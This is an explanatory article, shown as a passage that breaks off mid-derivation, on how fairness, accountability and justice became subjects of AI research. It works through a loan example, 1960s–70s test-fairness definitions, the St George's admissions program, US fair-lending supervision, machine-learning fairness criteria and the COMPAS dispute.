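# Fairness, accountability and justice in AI research: how they became subjects of study and how much attention they receive

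## What are fairness, accountability and justice as subjects of AI research?

Fairness, accountability and justice are related subjects of research on artificial intelligence and its effects on people. The researchers come from computer science, law, philosophy and the social sciences. Much of their work concerns automated decisions, in which software scores or ranks people and an institution acts on the result. FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, lists credit, insurance, healthcare, parole, social security and immigration among the decisions that such systems now make or inform.

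Credit is also a good running example. Suppose a bank trains a model on the records of past borrowers, some of whom defaulted. The model gives each new applicant a risk score, and the bank refuses anyone whose score is above a threshold. It refuses a woman called Jamila.

### Three questions about one refusal

Researchers on algorithmic fairness ask whether the bank's system treats people or groups differently without justification. They usually start by splitting the applicants by sex, race or age and checking whether approvals and errors differ between the groups. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey of AI, illustrates fairness work with the same kind of comparison. A gap alone doesn't settle whether the system is unfair, because the groups may differ in something that affects repayment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*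 describes a bank that accepts a white applicant and refuses a Black one because the Black applicant earns less. Two readers with the same numbers can disagree about this case. One will conclude that the applicants were not alike, so the different treatment is no evidence of unfairness. The other will reply that lower income is part of what race consists of in an unequal society, so the applicants may be alike after all.

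Some complaints involve no comparison with other people. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, the bank's records happen to include several people named Jamila who defaulted. A model trained on those records can treat the name as a sign of risk, although it has nothing to do with repaying a loan. If an applicant named Jamila is a good borrower, her complaint is that the bank misjudged her, and it would stand even if nobody else had applied. Some people reserve "fairness" for comparative complaints and call Jamila's kind a matter of "justice". The literature on algorithmic fairness covers both, and in AI research "justice" more often has a wider meaning.

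Researchers on accountability ask who must answer for the refusal. Many of them start from a definition by the political scientist Mark Bovens. As *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) explains it, an actor is accountable when it has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify itself to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgment. *Computer Says No* (2021) lists the five parts that the scholar Maranke Wieringa found in this definition: the actor, the forum, the relationship between them, the content of the account, and the consequences that may follow.

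In the bank's case, the actor might be the bank or the firm that sold it the model. The forum might be a regulator, a court or Jamila. The account could be anything from a one-line reason to a full record of how the developers tested the model, and the consequence could be a fine, a corrected decision or nothing. Any one of these parts can be missing while the others are present. A bank that publishes a long report on its model is transparent, but it is not accountable if nobody has the power to question it. Fairness doesn't guarantee accountability either, since a bank could treat every group alike and owe no one an explanation.

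The actor is often hard to identify because several parties build, sell, adjust and use the same system. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* suggests a moral guide, under which those who caused or contributed to a harm through faulty action are candidates for the actor's role, and those who suffered it, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum.

Researchers on justice ask whether the lending arrangement is itself defensible. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka (2026), in *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction*, define justice by what is due to people, and by the claims they can rightly make on each other and on institutions. They sort Western thought on the subject into six rival conceptions, and the bank looks quite different under each:

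- **Capitalist:** a distribution is just if it results from free exchange, so a bank that lends to whom it likes has wronged nobody.
- **Socialist:** goods should go to people according to need. A credit score then looks perverse, since the people who most need money are often the ones the model rates as least likely to repay.
- **Utilitarian:** the test is whether the lending raises total well-being.
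- **Fundamental rights:** institutions exist to secure equal basic rights and liberties for everyone.
- **Communitarian:** a community's own values and traditions determine who should get what.
- **Social justice,** in a narrow sense: marginalised groups must be able to voice their own needs and have them met, so the people whom banks turn away would have a say in what the score measures.

Much of the AI research that goes under the name of justice deals with power, resources and recognition, which means treating people as full participants in social life. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) describes a dispute over whether recognition is a good that can be shared out like money. The dispute matters in cases such as a loan form that counts wages as income but ignores unpaid care, because the form both affects who gets money and reflects a judgment about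 whose work counts.

In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, the economist Maximilian Kasy (2024) argues that most definitions of bias and fairness reflect the interests of the decision-maker, because they define bias as a departure from maximum profit. A bank that refused loans to exactly the unprofitable borrowers would pass such a test, regardless of how the refusals affected people. Kasy argues that researchers should measure how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare, both between groups and within them.

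There is no sharp line between fairness and justice. If every other lender buys the same model, or trains its own on the same faulty records, Jamila cannot borrow anywhere. According to the encyclopedia, Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary refusal by one lender is not a moral concern in itself, but that exclusion from a whole market may be. Such exclusion could count as unfairness, but a bank that checked only its own model would miss it, because the harm comes from how the market is organised. *What is the Point of Fairness?* (2019) examines cases about AI and disability, treating each first as a problem of fairness and then as a problem of justice.

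Some of this overlap will remain even with better definitions. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls fairness, justice and equality "essentially contested concepts", meaning that people may agree on what these concepts mean in the abstract but still disagree about how they relate to each other and what they require. Any count of papers on justice will therefore depend on which meaning is chosen.

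### Concerns, agendas and fields

People can worry about a subject long before anyone researches it in an organised way. A concern exists as soon as one person has it, such as a loan officer who suspects that the bank's model scores women more harshly. It becomes a research agenda when a group of people share questions, methods and a standard of success, so that one paper can build on another. For the bank's model, researchers might ask how to narrow a gap in error rates between two groups, compare their results on the same public data, and count a smaller gap with little loss of accuracy as success. An agenda becomes an institutionalised field when it has conferences, reviewers, courses and jobs that continue after the founders leave.

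In the autumn of 2017, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan were each teaching a course on fairness and ethics in machine learning, at Cornell, Berkeley and Princeton respectively. In *About the book*, a note on the textbook that grew out of their teaching, they describe the "rapid emergence" of fairness, accountability and transparency as a research field. They say it was messy, with a proliferation of terms, repeated rediscovery and conflicts between disciplines.

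Three conferences specialise in this work, and the two larger ones have met since 2018. One of these is FAccT, called FAT* until 2020, which is run by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. In 2026, FAccT drew a record 985 submissions and accepted 325. New algorithms are not its main subject. Of the accepted papers, 115 focused mainly on evaluation, 40 on power and practice, and only 32 on building or deploying systems. Justice is missing from the conference's name, but its 2027 call for papers lists "Justice, power, and inequality in computational systems" as a topic. The call also excludes work on purely hypothetical concerns.

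The ACM also runs the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) with the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. AIES (2026) draws its program chairs from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, and ethics and philosophy. Its topics include fairness, accountability across the chain of firms behind an AI product, the economic power of those who control AI, and keeping advanced systems under human control, which is more often associated with AI safety. The third conference, Equity and Access in Algorithms, Mechanisms, and Optimization (EAAMO), is much smaller. It published 15 papers in 2025, according to *Whose Safety?*, Silva's (2026) study with Serena Oduro of 69,290 papers from ten conferences.

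The mainstream venues are the large general conferences: NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR for machine learning, the AAAI conference for AI as a whole, and ACL and its sister conferences for language processing. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions. FAccT published 206 papers that year, by Silva's count. If just one in 25 of the NeurIPS papers dealt with fairness, that would be about as many papers as FAccT published in total. A survey of only the specialist conferences could therefore miss a large part of the research.

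### Right and wrong flags

Research on fairness and attempts to measure that research both use the same simple arithmetic. Suppose 100 people apply for a loan, the bank's model flags some of them as likely to default, and we also know whether each of them would repay the loan.

| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

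Four rates follow from the table:

- **Base rate:** the share of all applicants who would default, 20 out of 100, or 20%.
- **False positive rate:** the share of those who would repay whom the model wrongly flags, 8 out of 80, or 10%.
- **Precision:** the share of flagged applicants who would in fact default, 16 out of 24, or about 67%.
- **Recall:** the share of those who would default whom the model catches, 16 out of 20, or 80%. The 4 it misses make a false negative rate of 20%.

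The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both depend on the same 8 wrongly flagged people, but they have different denominators. The false positive rate is the share of good borrowers who are flagged, which here is one in ten. Precision is the share of all flags that are correct, which here is about two in three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mistakenly defines the false positive rate as wrong flags divided by all flags, which is one minus precision. Fairness researchers calculate such rates separately for each group and ask which should be equal. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model generally cannot equalise them all.

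A real bank cannot fill in the whole table, because it never learns which 8 of the 24 people it refused in the top row would have repaid. It observes outcomes only for the people it accepted, of whom 4 defaulted and 72 did not. The bank cannot calculate precision, recall or the false positive rate from that row alone.

Now suppose the 100 are research papers, 20 of them about fairness, and a search does the flagging. The table stays the same. The search finds 16 of the 20 papers, misses 4, and wrongly flags 8 others, perhaps because they use "bias" in its statistical sense. But a different row is now easy to check. Anyone can read the 24 flagged papers and work out the precision. Finding the 4 missed papers requires going through the 76 that the search didn't flag, or at least a good sample of them.

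The base rate also takes on a new role, because the share of papers about fairness is the very thing the search is meant to discover. The share of flagged papers, 24%, is too high. The correct number comes from multiplying the flags by precision, which leaves the right ones, and then dividing by recall, which adds back the missed ones:

relevant papers = flagged papers × precision ÷ recall = 24 × (16/24) ÷ (16/20) = 20

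Silva's study provides a full-scale example of the same calculation. It defines AI ethics as research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, including discrimination, unaccountable decisions and the unjust distribution of burdens. A language model first screened every title and abstract for AI ethics, with instructions to keep a paper when in doubt, which favours recall over precision. It flagged 5,202 papers. A second, more detailed pass dropped those that mentioned ethics only as a side note and kept 4,226. If the second pass was correct, the first screen had a precision of 81.2%.

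Recall, the share of ethics papers that the screen caught, is harder to estimate. A model from a different family agreed with 98% of the decisions to keep or drop a paper in a sample. This suggests the decisions are consistent, but both models could have missed the same papers. If the screen caught 90% of the ethics papers, the true number would be closer to 4,700.

### Ways to measure attention

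The simplest measure of the attention a subject receives is the number of papers about it, which shows how much work there is to read and build on. This number also tends to rise when conferences grow, even if interest in the subject has not increased.

A subject's share of all papers corrects for the growth of the field. If a conference accepts 1,000 papers, 50 of them on fairness, and five years later accepts 3,000, 150 of them on fairness, the count has tripled but the share is still 5%. The ten conferences in Silva's study grew by nearly that much, from 6,946 papers in 2020 to 20,160 in 2025, so a subject needed almost three times as many papers to keep the same share. The AI Index's count of papers on "responsible AI", an umbrella label that includes fairness, rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025, while their share at the general conferences stayed at roughly 8%.

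Citations, the references that later papers make to an earlier one, are some evidence of how research is used. A hundred papers that nobody cites represent a different kind of attention from one paper that everybody cites, and a count or share of papers cannot show that difference. But citations take years to build up, and they can come from critics as well as followers.

Researchers study who works together by drawing a network in which each point is an author and each line joins two authors who have written a paper together. Clusters with few lines between them suggest communities that seldom collaborate. Roytburg and Miller have used this method to study the separation between AI safety and AI ethics. The network does not show what the papers are about, so two groups that never write together may still be working on the same problem.

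## Who worked on these questions before machine learning did?

American psychologists were arguing over mathematical definitions of fairness by the late 1960s, using much the same arithmetic as in the loan example. US banks have tested their credit models for discrimination for decades. Most of this work took place outside computer science, and many of the people who later studied algorithmic fairness did not build on it.

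### Fair tests, 1964 to 1976

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed racial discrimination by employers with at least 15 staff, and by universities and other bodies that receive federal money. Many of these institutions used standardised tests to choose people, so critics soon asked whether the tests discriminated. In 1964 an Illinois examiner ruled that Motorola had discriminated against Leon Myart, a Black job applicant, because its five-minute screening test took no account of cultural disadvantage. On appeal, the state's Supreme Court found that Myart had actually passed the test, and it declined to rule on whether the test was fair.

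*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces the research that followed. In 1966 the psychologist Robert Guion defined unfair discrimination as people with equal chances of succeeding in a job having unequal chances of being hired. He saw that this definition was hard to apply, because an employer can observe who succeeds after being hired, but not anyone's probability of success beforehand.

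T. Anne Cleary, of the Educational Testing Service, defined test bias through errors of prediction. Her method used a single line to predict all students' college grades from their test scores. If one group consistently earned better grades than the line predicted, the test was biased against that group. Cleary applied this method to the SAT, the US college entrance test, with Black and white students at three colleges, and found little evidence of bias. She identified the students' race partly from class photographs and a list kept by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted better grades for Black students than they went on to receive. The test could still be biased against them because, as Hutchinson and Mitchell point out, the grades could be more biased than the SAT.

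In 1971 Robert Thorndike objected that such comparisons assume a perfectly unbiased measure of success. He also shifted attention from whether a test is fair to whether it is used fairly. He argued that a college could set different cut-offs for different groups so that each group's number of places matched its number of likely successes. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed instead that people who would succeed should have the same chance of selection in every group, which means equal recall. Robert Linn described a rule of equal precision the same year, without endorsing it.

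A made-up example shows how much these rules differ. A college has 100 applicants from group A, 50 of whom would succeed, and 100 from group B, 20 of whom would succeed.

| | Admitted | Of these, succeed | Precision | Recall | Admitted ÷ would succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 40 | 80% | 80% | 1.0 |
| Group B, same cut-off | 10 | 8 | 80% | 40% | 0.5 |
| Group B, lower cut-off | 20 | 12 | 60% | 60% | 1.0 |
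| Group B, lowest cut-off | 32 | 16 | 50% | 80% | 1.6 |

With the same cut-off for everyone, the college admits 10 people from group B. Precision is then equal, as in Linn's rule, so an admitted student is equally likely to succeed whichever group they come from. Cole's rule requires the college to admit 32 people from group B, which makes a capable applicant from either group equally likely to get in. Thorndike's rule requires 20, and each of the three numbers has a reasonable defence. Thorndike's number falls between the other two because his ratio is recall divided by precision.

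Richard Darlington had already proved a conflict of this kind in 1971. He rewrote the definitions as correlations between group membership, test score and later performance. Suppose that group and performance have a correlation of 0.2, and score and performance a correlation of 0.5. The correlation between group and score should then be:

- 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 on Cleary's definition;
- 0.2 on Thorndike's;
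- 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 on a third definition, under which group makes no difference to the score once performance is taken into account;
- 0 on a fourth, under which scores have no correlation with group at all.

Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions agree only if the test predicts performance perfectly or if performance is unrelated to group. Cleary's also has the odd consequence that the worse a test predicts performance, the more its scores must differ between the groups to count as unbiased.

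In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick added combined rules, including one that requires both equal recall and equal false positive rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell match most of these proposals to criteria that machine-learning researchers introduced decades later:

| Earlier proposal | Requirement | Later counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Guion, 1966 | Equal chance of hiring for equal chance of success | Individual fairness |
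| Cleary, 1966 | One prediction line fits every group | Sufficiency |
| Thorndike, 1971 | Equal ratio of people selected to people who would succeed | None |
| Darlington's third, 1971 | No link between group and score, given performance | Separation |
| Darlington's fourth, 1971 | No correlation between group and score | Demographic parity |
| Cole, 1973 | Equal recall | Equality of opportunity |
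| Linn, 1973 | Equal precision | Predictive parity |
| Petersen and Novick, 1976 | Equal recall and equal false positive rates | Equalised odds |

Guion's definition is a special case of its counterpart, and Cleary's and Darlington's definitions match theirs exactly only if the variables follow a normal distribution.

The *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted a whole issue to the subject in March 1976, and research on quantitative definitions seems to have stopped soon afterwards. By then several participants had concluded that statistics could not settle the matter. Linn wrote that the models had values built into them and that people needed to debate those values openly. Petersen and Novick thought the criteria could justify the discrimination they were supposed to correct. They wanted institutions to maximise expected utility and to count equal opportunity as part of it. In 2001,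 Cole and Michael Zieky wrote that three decades of research had produced no analysis that could show unequivocally whether a test was fair.

Hutchinson and Mitchell argue that this line of research stopped because the researchers drifted away from the needs of politics and law, towards a search for one unambiguous definition. This is hard to prove, but what happened next fits their account. Test-makers kept a more modest method, differential item functioning, which checks whether people of equal ability but different groups do equally well on a single question. They could act on the result by examining a suspect question and removing it. By contrast, Congress in 1991 banned a form of score adjustment that the US Employment Service had introduced without public debate in 1981. The service ranked test-takers within their own ethnic group, which gives every group the same spread of scores.

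### An admissions program at St George's

Thorndike's worry about the measure of success applied at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, which received about 12 applications for each of its 150 places. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to choose whom to interview, hoping to save work and make selection more consistent. Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in *A blot on the profession*, describe how he studied the selection panel's choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its gradings had a 90–95% correlation with the panel's. By 1982 the program did all of the initial selection.

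The application form didn't ask about race, so the school inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and people from ethnic minorities then received worse scores regardless of their academic record. William Evans, a junior administrator, warned his manager in 1984 that the program discriminated, and the manager told him to keep it confidential.

Two years later Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, happened to walk past Evans's open door while Evans was processing applications. In *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls asking Evans to enter one applicant as a white man, which produced a score of 19, and then as a woman who was not white, which produced a score of 37. Lower scores were better, and this change was enough to turn an interview into a rejection. Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found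 the school guilty of discrimination. According to *A Blot on the Profession*, as many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The school later offered places to three people it had rejected.

The program worked well by its author's standard because it copied the panel's decisions, but the panel was prejudiced. A check like Cleary's would probably have found little wrong if it had used the panel's gradings as the measure of success. The program also made the prejudice much easier to demonstrate. Evans could change just the entries for an applicant's sex and race and run the program again, whereas nobody could ask the panel to judge the same applicant again with only those two details changed.

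There is good evidence that the problem went beyond St George's and its computer. At the time of the inquiry, 12% of St George's students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* followed 6,901 people who applied to the UK's 28 medical schools in 1990. Applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to get in, even allowing for qualifications and some other differences. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggests that selectors were reacting to the names.

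### Kinds of bias and barriers to accountability

In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into three categories, according to a summary in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices, as at St George's. Technical bias comes from technical constraints. For example, a booking screen that has room for only ten flights and lists them alphabetically favours airlines whose names begin with A. Emergent bias arises when a system is in use. A program designed around British school-leavers might misjudge older applicants if a school later began to admit them, although nobody had meant to exclude them.

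The categories need different remedies. A longer list or a random order would fix the booking screen. At St George's, ordinary improvements to the program would only have made it copy the panel more closely.

According to the encyclopedia, algorithmic bias was a fully established academic subject by the late 1990s. That seems early, since Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan still found the field messy two decades later.

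Nissenbaum also published a paper on accountability in 1996. Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, she held that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it through faulty action. They are accountable if they step forward to answer for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes this from legal liability, which is largely about who must pay compensation. Nissenbaum feared that computers would lead to more and more harms for which nobody stepped forward, sometimes out of honest confusion and sometimes to avoid blame. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that killed and injured patients with overdoses in the 1980s.

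She identified four barriers, which she revisited with three colleagues in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*:

- **Many hands:** when many people contribute to a system, it is hard to trace who caused a harm. At St George's, Franglen wrote the program, the panel's choices shaped it, and a senior committee reviewed it and saw nothing wrong.
- **Bugs:** developers present errors as an unavoidable part of software, so that a mistake no longer looks like anyone's faulty action.
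- **Blaming the computer:** people talk as if the machine were the one that acted. A loan officer who tells Jamila that "the system" refused her makes it harder to find the person who should answer.
- **Ownership without liability:** a software company owns and sells a product, but its terms of service disclaim responsibility for what the product does. Everyone may know whose fault a failure was, and the company still owes nothing.

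Removing one barrier can strengthen another. After the St George's case, the Commission for Racial Equality recommended that no one person should have sole responsibility for any stage of selection. This protects applicants from a single prejudiced selector, but it also divides responsibility among more people, which can make it harder to hold any of them to account. The Commission also advised that everyone who takes part in selection must find out what the program contains, which partly offsets this problem.

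### Fair lending in US banks

American lenders have long faced an outside body that can demand answers. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbid discrimination in housing and credit. Two later laws support them, one from 1975 that makes lenders disclose data on individual mortgages and one from 1977 that requires lenders to serve poorer neighbourhoods.

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means basing a decision on a protected characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means using a practice that puts one group at a disadvantage without an adequate business reason, regardless of intent.

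Enforcement sets lending apart from employment. The federal agency that enforces the law against job discrimination relies almost entirely on complaints from people who believe they are victims. Financial regulators can also send examiners into a bank without a complaint or any suspicion of wrongdoing.

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how this works in practice. Every interviewee at a covered institution described a unit responsible for fair lending. Staff sort the variables in a model into green, yellow and red lists, and keep the red ones out. They then test the riskiest models for disparate impact. Outside mortgages, lenders generally don't record their customers' race, so many estimate it from surname and address, a guess similar to the one St George's had used to mark applicants down.

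Interviewees said that regulators' examinations drove this work far more than the threat of lawsuits. One lawyer said, "we go through fair lending exams all the time". But examiners seemed satisfied with tests for race and sex, so firms mostly tested for those, although the law also protects other groups.

Firms' responses to test results varied widely. If a model showed a disparity, most firms removed one variable at a time and retrained the model, looking for a version that was fairer and about as accurate. A few built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1–2% of the best. Business executives made the final decision, and many would accept almost no loss of performance. One interviewee had met modellers who considered a change of 0.000001 in a standard performance score meaningful. Another asked why the same firms tolerated a decline of 2.5%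 or 5% before they retrained an ageing model.

At one institution, staff compared each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate, and considered the legal risk low if the two matched. Marshall Jones had proposed nearly the same test in 1973, under the name "mean fair". This kind of test has the same weakness as Cleary's, because it takes past outcomes as given even if discrimination helped produce them.

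Black and colleagues conclude that supervision led firms to do a minimum of fairness work that is largely absent elsewhere. The interviews support this fairly well, since even interviewees frustrated with their employers said the work would not happen without regulators. But the sample left out smaller institutions and state regulators, and the study had no matched comparison group of unregulated firms. Supervision is also easy to withdraw. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, essentially ended its disparate-impact reviews with a memo. After the interviews, the Bureau removed disparate-impact liability from the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

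### What machine-learning researchers inherited and overlooked

Hutchinson and Mitchell show that the old and new fairness criteria resemble each other, but that doesn't mean the later researchers had read the earlier work. Much of the similarity looks like rediscovery. From about 2011, machine-learning researchers again defined fairness by comparing groups and again proved that several definitions could not all be satisfied at once.

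Machine-learning researchers paid less attention to whether fairness is a property of a model or of how it is used. Developers sometimes trained a model to be fair at one cut-off, usually 0.5, although a bank might choose another and get very different results. In 2019 Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no machine-learning counterpart to differential item functioning. They suggested one for loans, in which researchers would take people with the same predicted chance of repayment and check whether their incomes differ between groups. Researchers could use any difference to decide where to look for the cause of a disparity, which they cannot do with a single fairness score.

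The experience of the banks had little influence either. Many published methods use data on race or sex during model building, and many lenders fear that this would itself count as disparate treatment. Some lenders don't even let model builders see fairness test results. One engineer told Black and colleagues that builders would hear only that they had to change the model, not what was wrong with it.

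## How did fairness become a machine-learning problem?

Computer scientists began studying fairness through data mining, the search for patterns in large sets of records. Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini published *Discrimination-aware data mining* in 2008, but for several years only a few papers a year followed. Interest grew quickly after May 2016, when journalists alleged that a risk score a Florida county used to assess defendants was racially biased. The company behind the score denied it, and within months several groups of researchers had proved that both sides' numbers could be correct.

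### Rules and stand-ins

Pedreschi and his colleagues studied rules that a program extracts from past decisions, such as "refuse car loans to people from this district". To test a rule, they added a protected characteristic to it and checked how much the outcome changed. Suppose a bank refused 20% of all applicants from the district but 60% of the women among them. Adding sex to the rule triples the refusal rate, and a ratio above an agreed limit counts as discrimination.

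Deleting sex and race from the data doesn't prevent this, because other details can stand in for them. In a segregated city, a postcode reveals a lot about race. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) cites the 2008 paper for this point and calls the stand-ins "redundant encodings".

Other researchers soon tried to change the models themselves. In 2009 Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy built classifiers whose decisions had to be independent of group membership. This requirement, called demographic parity, would require a bank to approve the same share of applicants from every group. Kamiran and Calders also developed "massaging", which changes the recorded outcomes of some people near the borderline before the model learns from the data (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022, *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*).

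### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) argued in *Fairness Through Awareness* that a company can satisfy demographic parity and still treat individuals terribly. A firm could deliberately invite many weak minority candidates to interviews, then cite their poor performance as a reason to stop. It could also choose badly out of ignorance. Suppose the most talented students in one group study engineering and those in another study finance. A firm that looks only for economists will get the best people from one group and weaker people from the other, even if it hires equal shares of both.

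Dwork and colleagues proposed a rule about pairs of people instead. If two people are similar for the task at hand, a classifier should treat them similarly. Their rule needs a distance *d*, which runs from 0 for people who are alike to 1 for people who have nothing relevant in common. The classifier *M* gives each person a set of probabilities, one for each possible outcome, and *D* measures how far apart two such sets are. For every pair of people *x* and *y*, the classifier must satisfy what mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition:

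D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

For a loan, *D* is the difference between two applicants' chances of approval. If Jamila and another applicant are 0.1 apart and the other applicant has an 80% chance, hers must be between 70% and 90%. If they are 1 apart, the rule allows any difference between their chances.

The rule applies to each applicant's chance of approval because a strict cut-off would break it. Two applicants on either side of the bank's threshold may be almost identical, yet their chances of getting the loan would be 100% and 0%. To follow the rule, the bank would have to let the chance of approval rise gradually, so a lottery would decide some cases in the middle.

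Many classifiers pass this test, including a useless one that gives everybody the same chance, so the bank can choose the one that best suits its business. Dwork and colleagues showed that this choice is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. They also wanted the guarantee to hold even if nobody trusts the bank, so they made the data holder responsible for enforcing it.

The hard part is choosing the distance between two applicants, meaning how alike they are for the purposes of a loan. People who argue over whether a refusal was fair mostly disagree about this. If the distance counts income, a richer and a poorer applicant are far apart and the bank is allowed to treat them differently, but they may be close together if the distance corrects for the effects of past discrimination on income.

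Dwork and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty. They suggested that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might set the distance, and that it should be public and open to revision. They cited credit scores as an existing measure, but a credit score may carry the bias the rule is supposed to remove. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, a review that grew out of a March 2018 workshop, makes the same complaint, that defining the measure would seem to require solving a hard fairness problem first.

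A later paper, *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018), requires experts to judge the similarity of only a small sample of pairs of people. A sample cannot guarantee that every pair of similar people is treated similarly, so the paper's guarantee is weaker. Roughly, if two groups of people are similar on average, the classifier must treat them similarly on average.

Even with a perfect distance, treating similar people similarly can leave a gap between groups that would trouble many people. Suppose almost all members of a minority have low credit scores, and a bank advertises its better loan only to people with high scores and a worse one to everyone else. Similar people get similar treatment, but hardly anyone in the minority sees the better offer. A hostile bank could replace the worse offer with an insulting one, which would drive away most of the minority and few other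 customers. Dwork and colleagues suggested handling such cases by imposing parity between the groups and keeping the similarity rule within each group.

### How ordinary data mining discriminates

Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst connected these technical problems to US employment law in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016). They showed that an employer could discriminate through quite ordinary steps in building a model:

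- Someone has to turn "a good employee" into something a computer can count, such as sales or years in the job, and the choice may favour one group.
- The training examples may record past prejudice, as they did at St George's, or may cover some groups badly.
- The available details may be too coarse. The reputation of a person's college says little about a talented applicant who couldn't afford a famous one.
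- Details that do help to predict performance may also reveal group membership.

An employer can use any of these steps to hide deliberate discrimination, but they can also produce discrimination that nobody intended. In that case, a lawsuit would have to rest on disparate impact, and an employer probably has an adequate business reason to use a model that predicts performance. Barocas and Selbst concluded that the law would often permit such a model, even if the patterns it found came from earlier discrimination.

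Differences in group size can also make a model unfair, even without prejudice in the data. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* gives an example in which majority students hire tutors for the SAT and take it several times, while minority students do neither. The same score then predicts different college results in the two groups. A model that ignores group membership and minimises its total error will mostly fit the majority, because that group is larger, and will make more mistakes about the minority.

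### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. On 23 May 2016, the newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, in which Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) concluded that the program was biased against Black people.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Through a public records request, the journalists obtained the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014 and kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial. They matched these people to court records by name and date of birth, and a check of 400 cases found mistakes in just under 4%. They defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, excluding minor offenses such as traffic tickets. To calculate the error rates, they used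 7,214 people with enough follow-up and counted every score of 5 or more as a flag.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, the score had flagged Black defendants at almost twice the rate of white defendants. It had also missed a much larger share of the white defendants who were arrested again than of the Black defendants who were.

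Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS and now trades as Equivant, analysed the same data and rejected the charge "unequivocally", according to its *Response to ProPublica*. It relied on the last row of the table. A flag was about equally likely to be right for either race, so a judge had no reason to read it differently. ProPublica accepted that about 60% of flagged people reoffended in both groups, but replied that the wrong predictions still fell much more heavily on Black defendants. The two sides largely agreed on the facts but disagreed about which row measured bias.

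Critics also objected that a score of 5 was too low a threshold for calling someone risky, but raising the threshold did not remove the racial disparity. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to be flagged as risky.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later revealed a more serious problem. ProPublica had applied its two-year limit to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did, so the data contained too many reoffenders. The overall reoffending rate should have been about 36% instead of 45%. This error distorts precision, but it hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only from people who did not reoffend and the second only from people who did, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

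The data also show that the score was unfair to women by Northpointe's own standard, but this attracted far less attention. Of the men with a high score, 61% reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of the women, so the same label meant a lower risk for women. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

All of these figures use arrests as a measure of crime. If the police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, some of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects policing. A score can then also look equally precise for both races partly because the arrests are biased in the same way as the score. Cleary's test of the SAT had the same weakness.

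### Why both sides could be right

The conflict comes from simple arithmetic. Suppose a share *p* of a group of *N* people will reoffend. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value, or precision.

1. The score correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) people.
2. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. With a precision of 60%, for example, there are two wrong flags for every three correct ones.
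3. The number of wrong flags is therefore N × p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
4. Dividing by the N × (1 − p) people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

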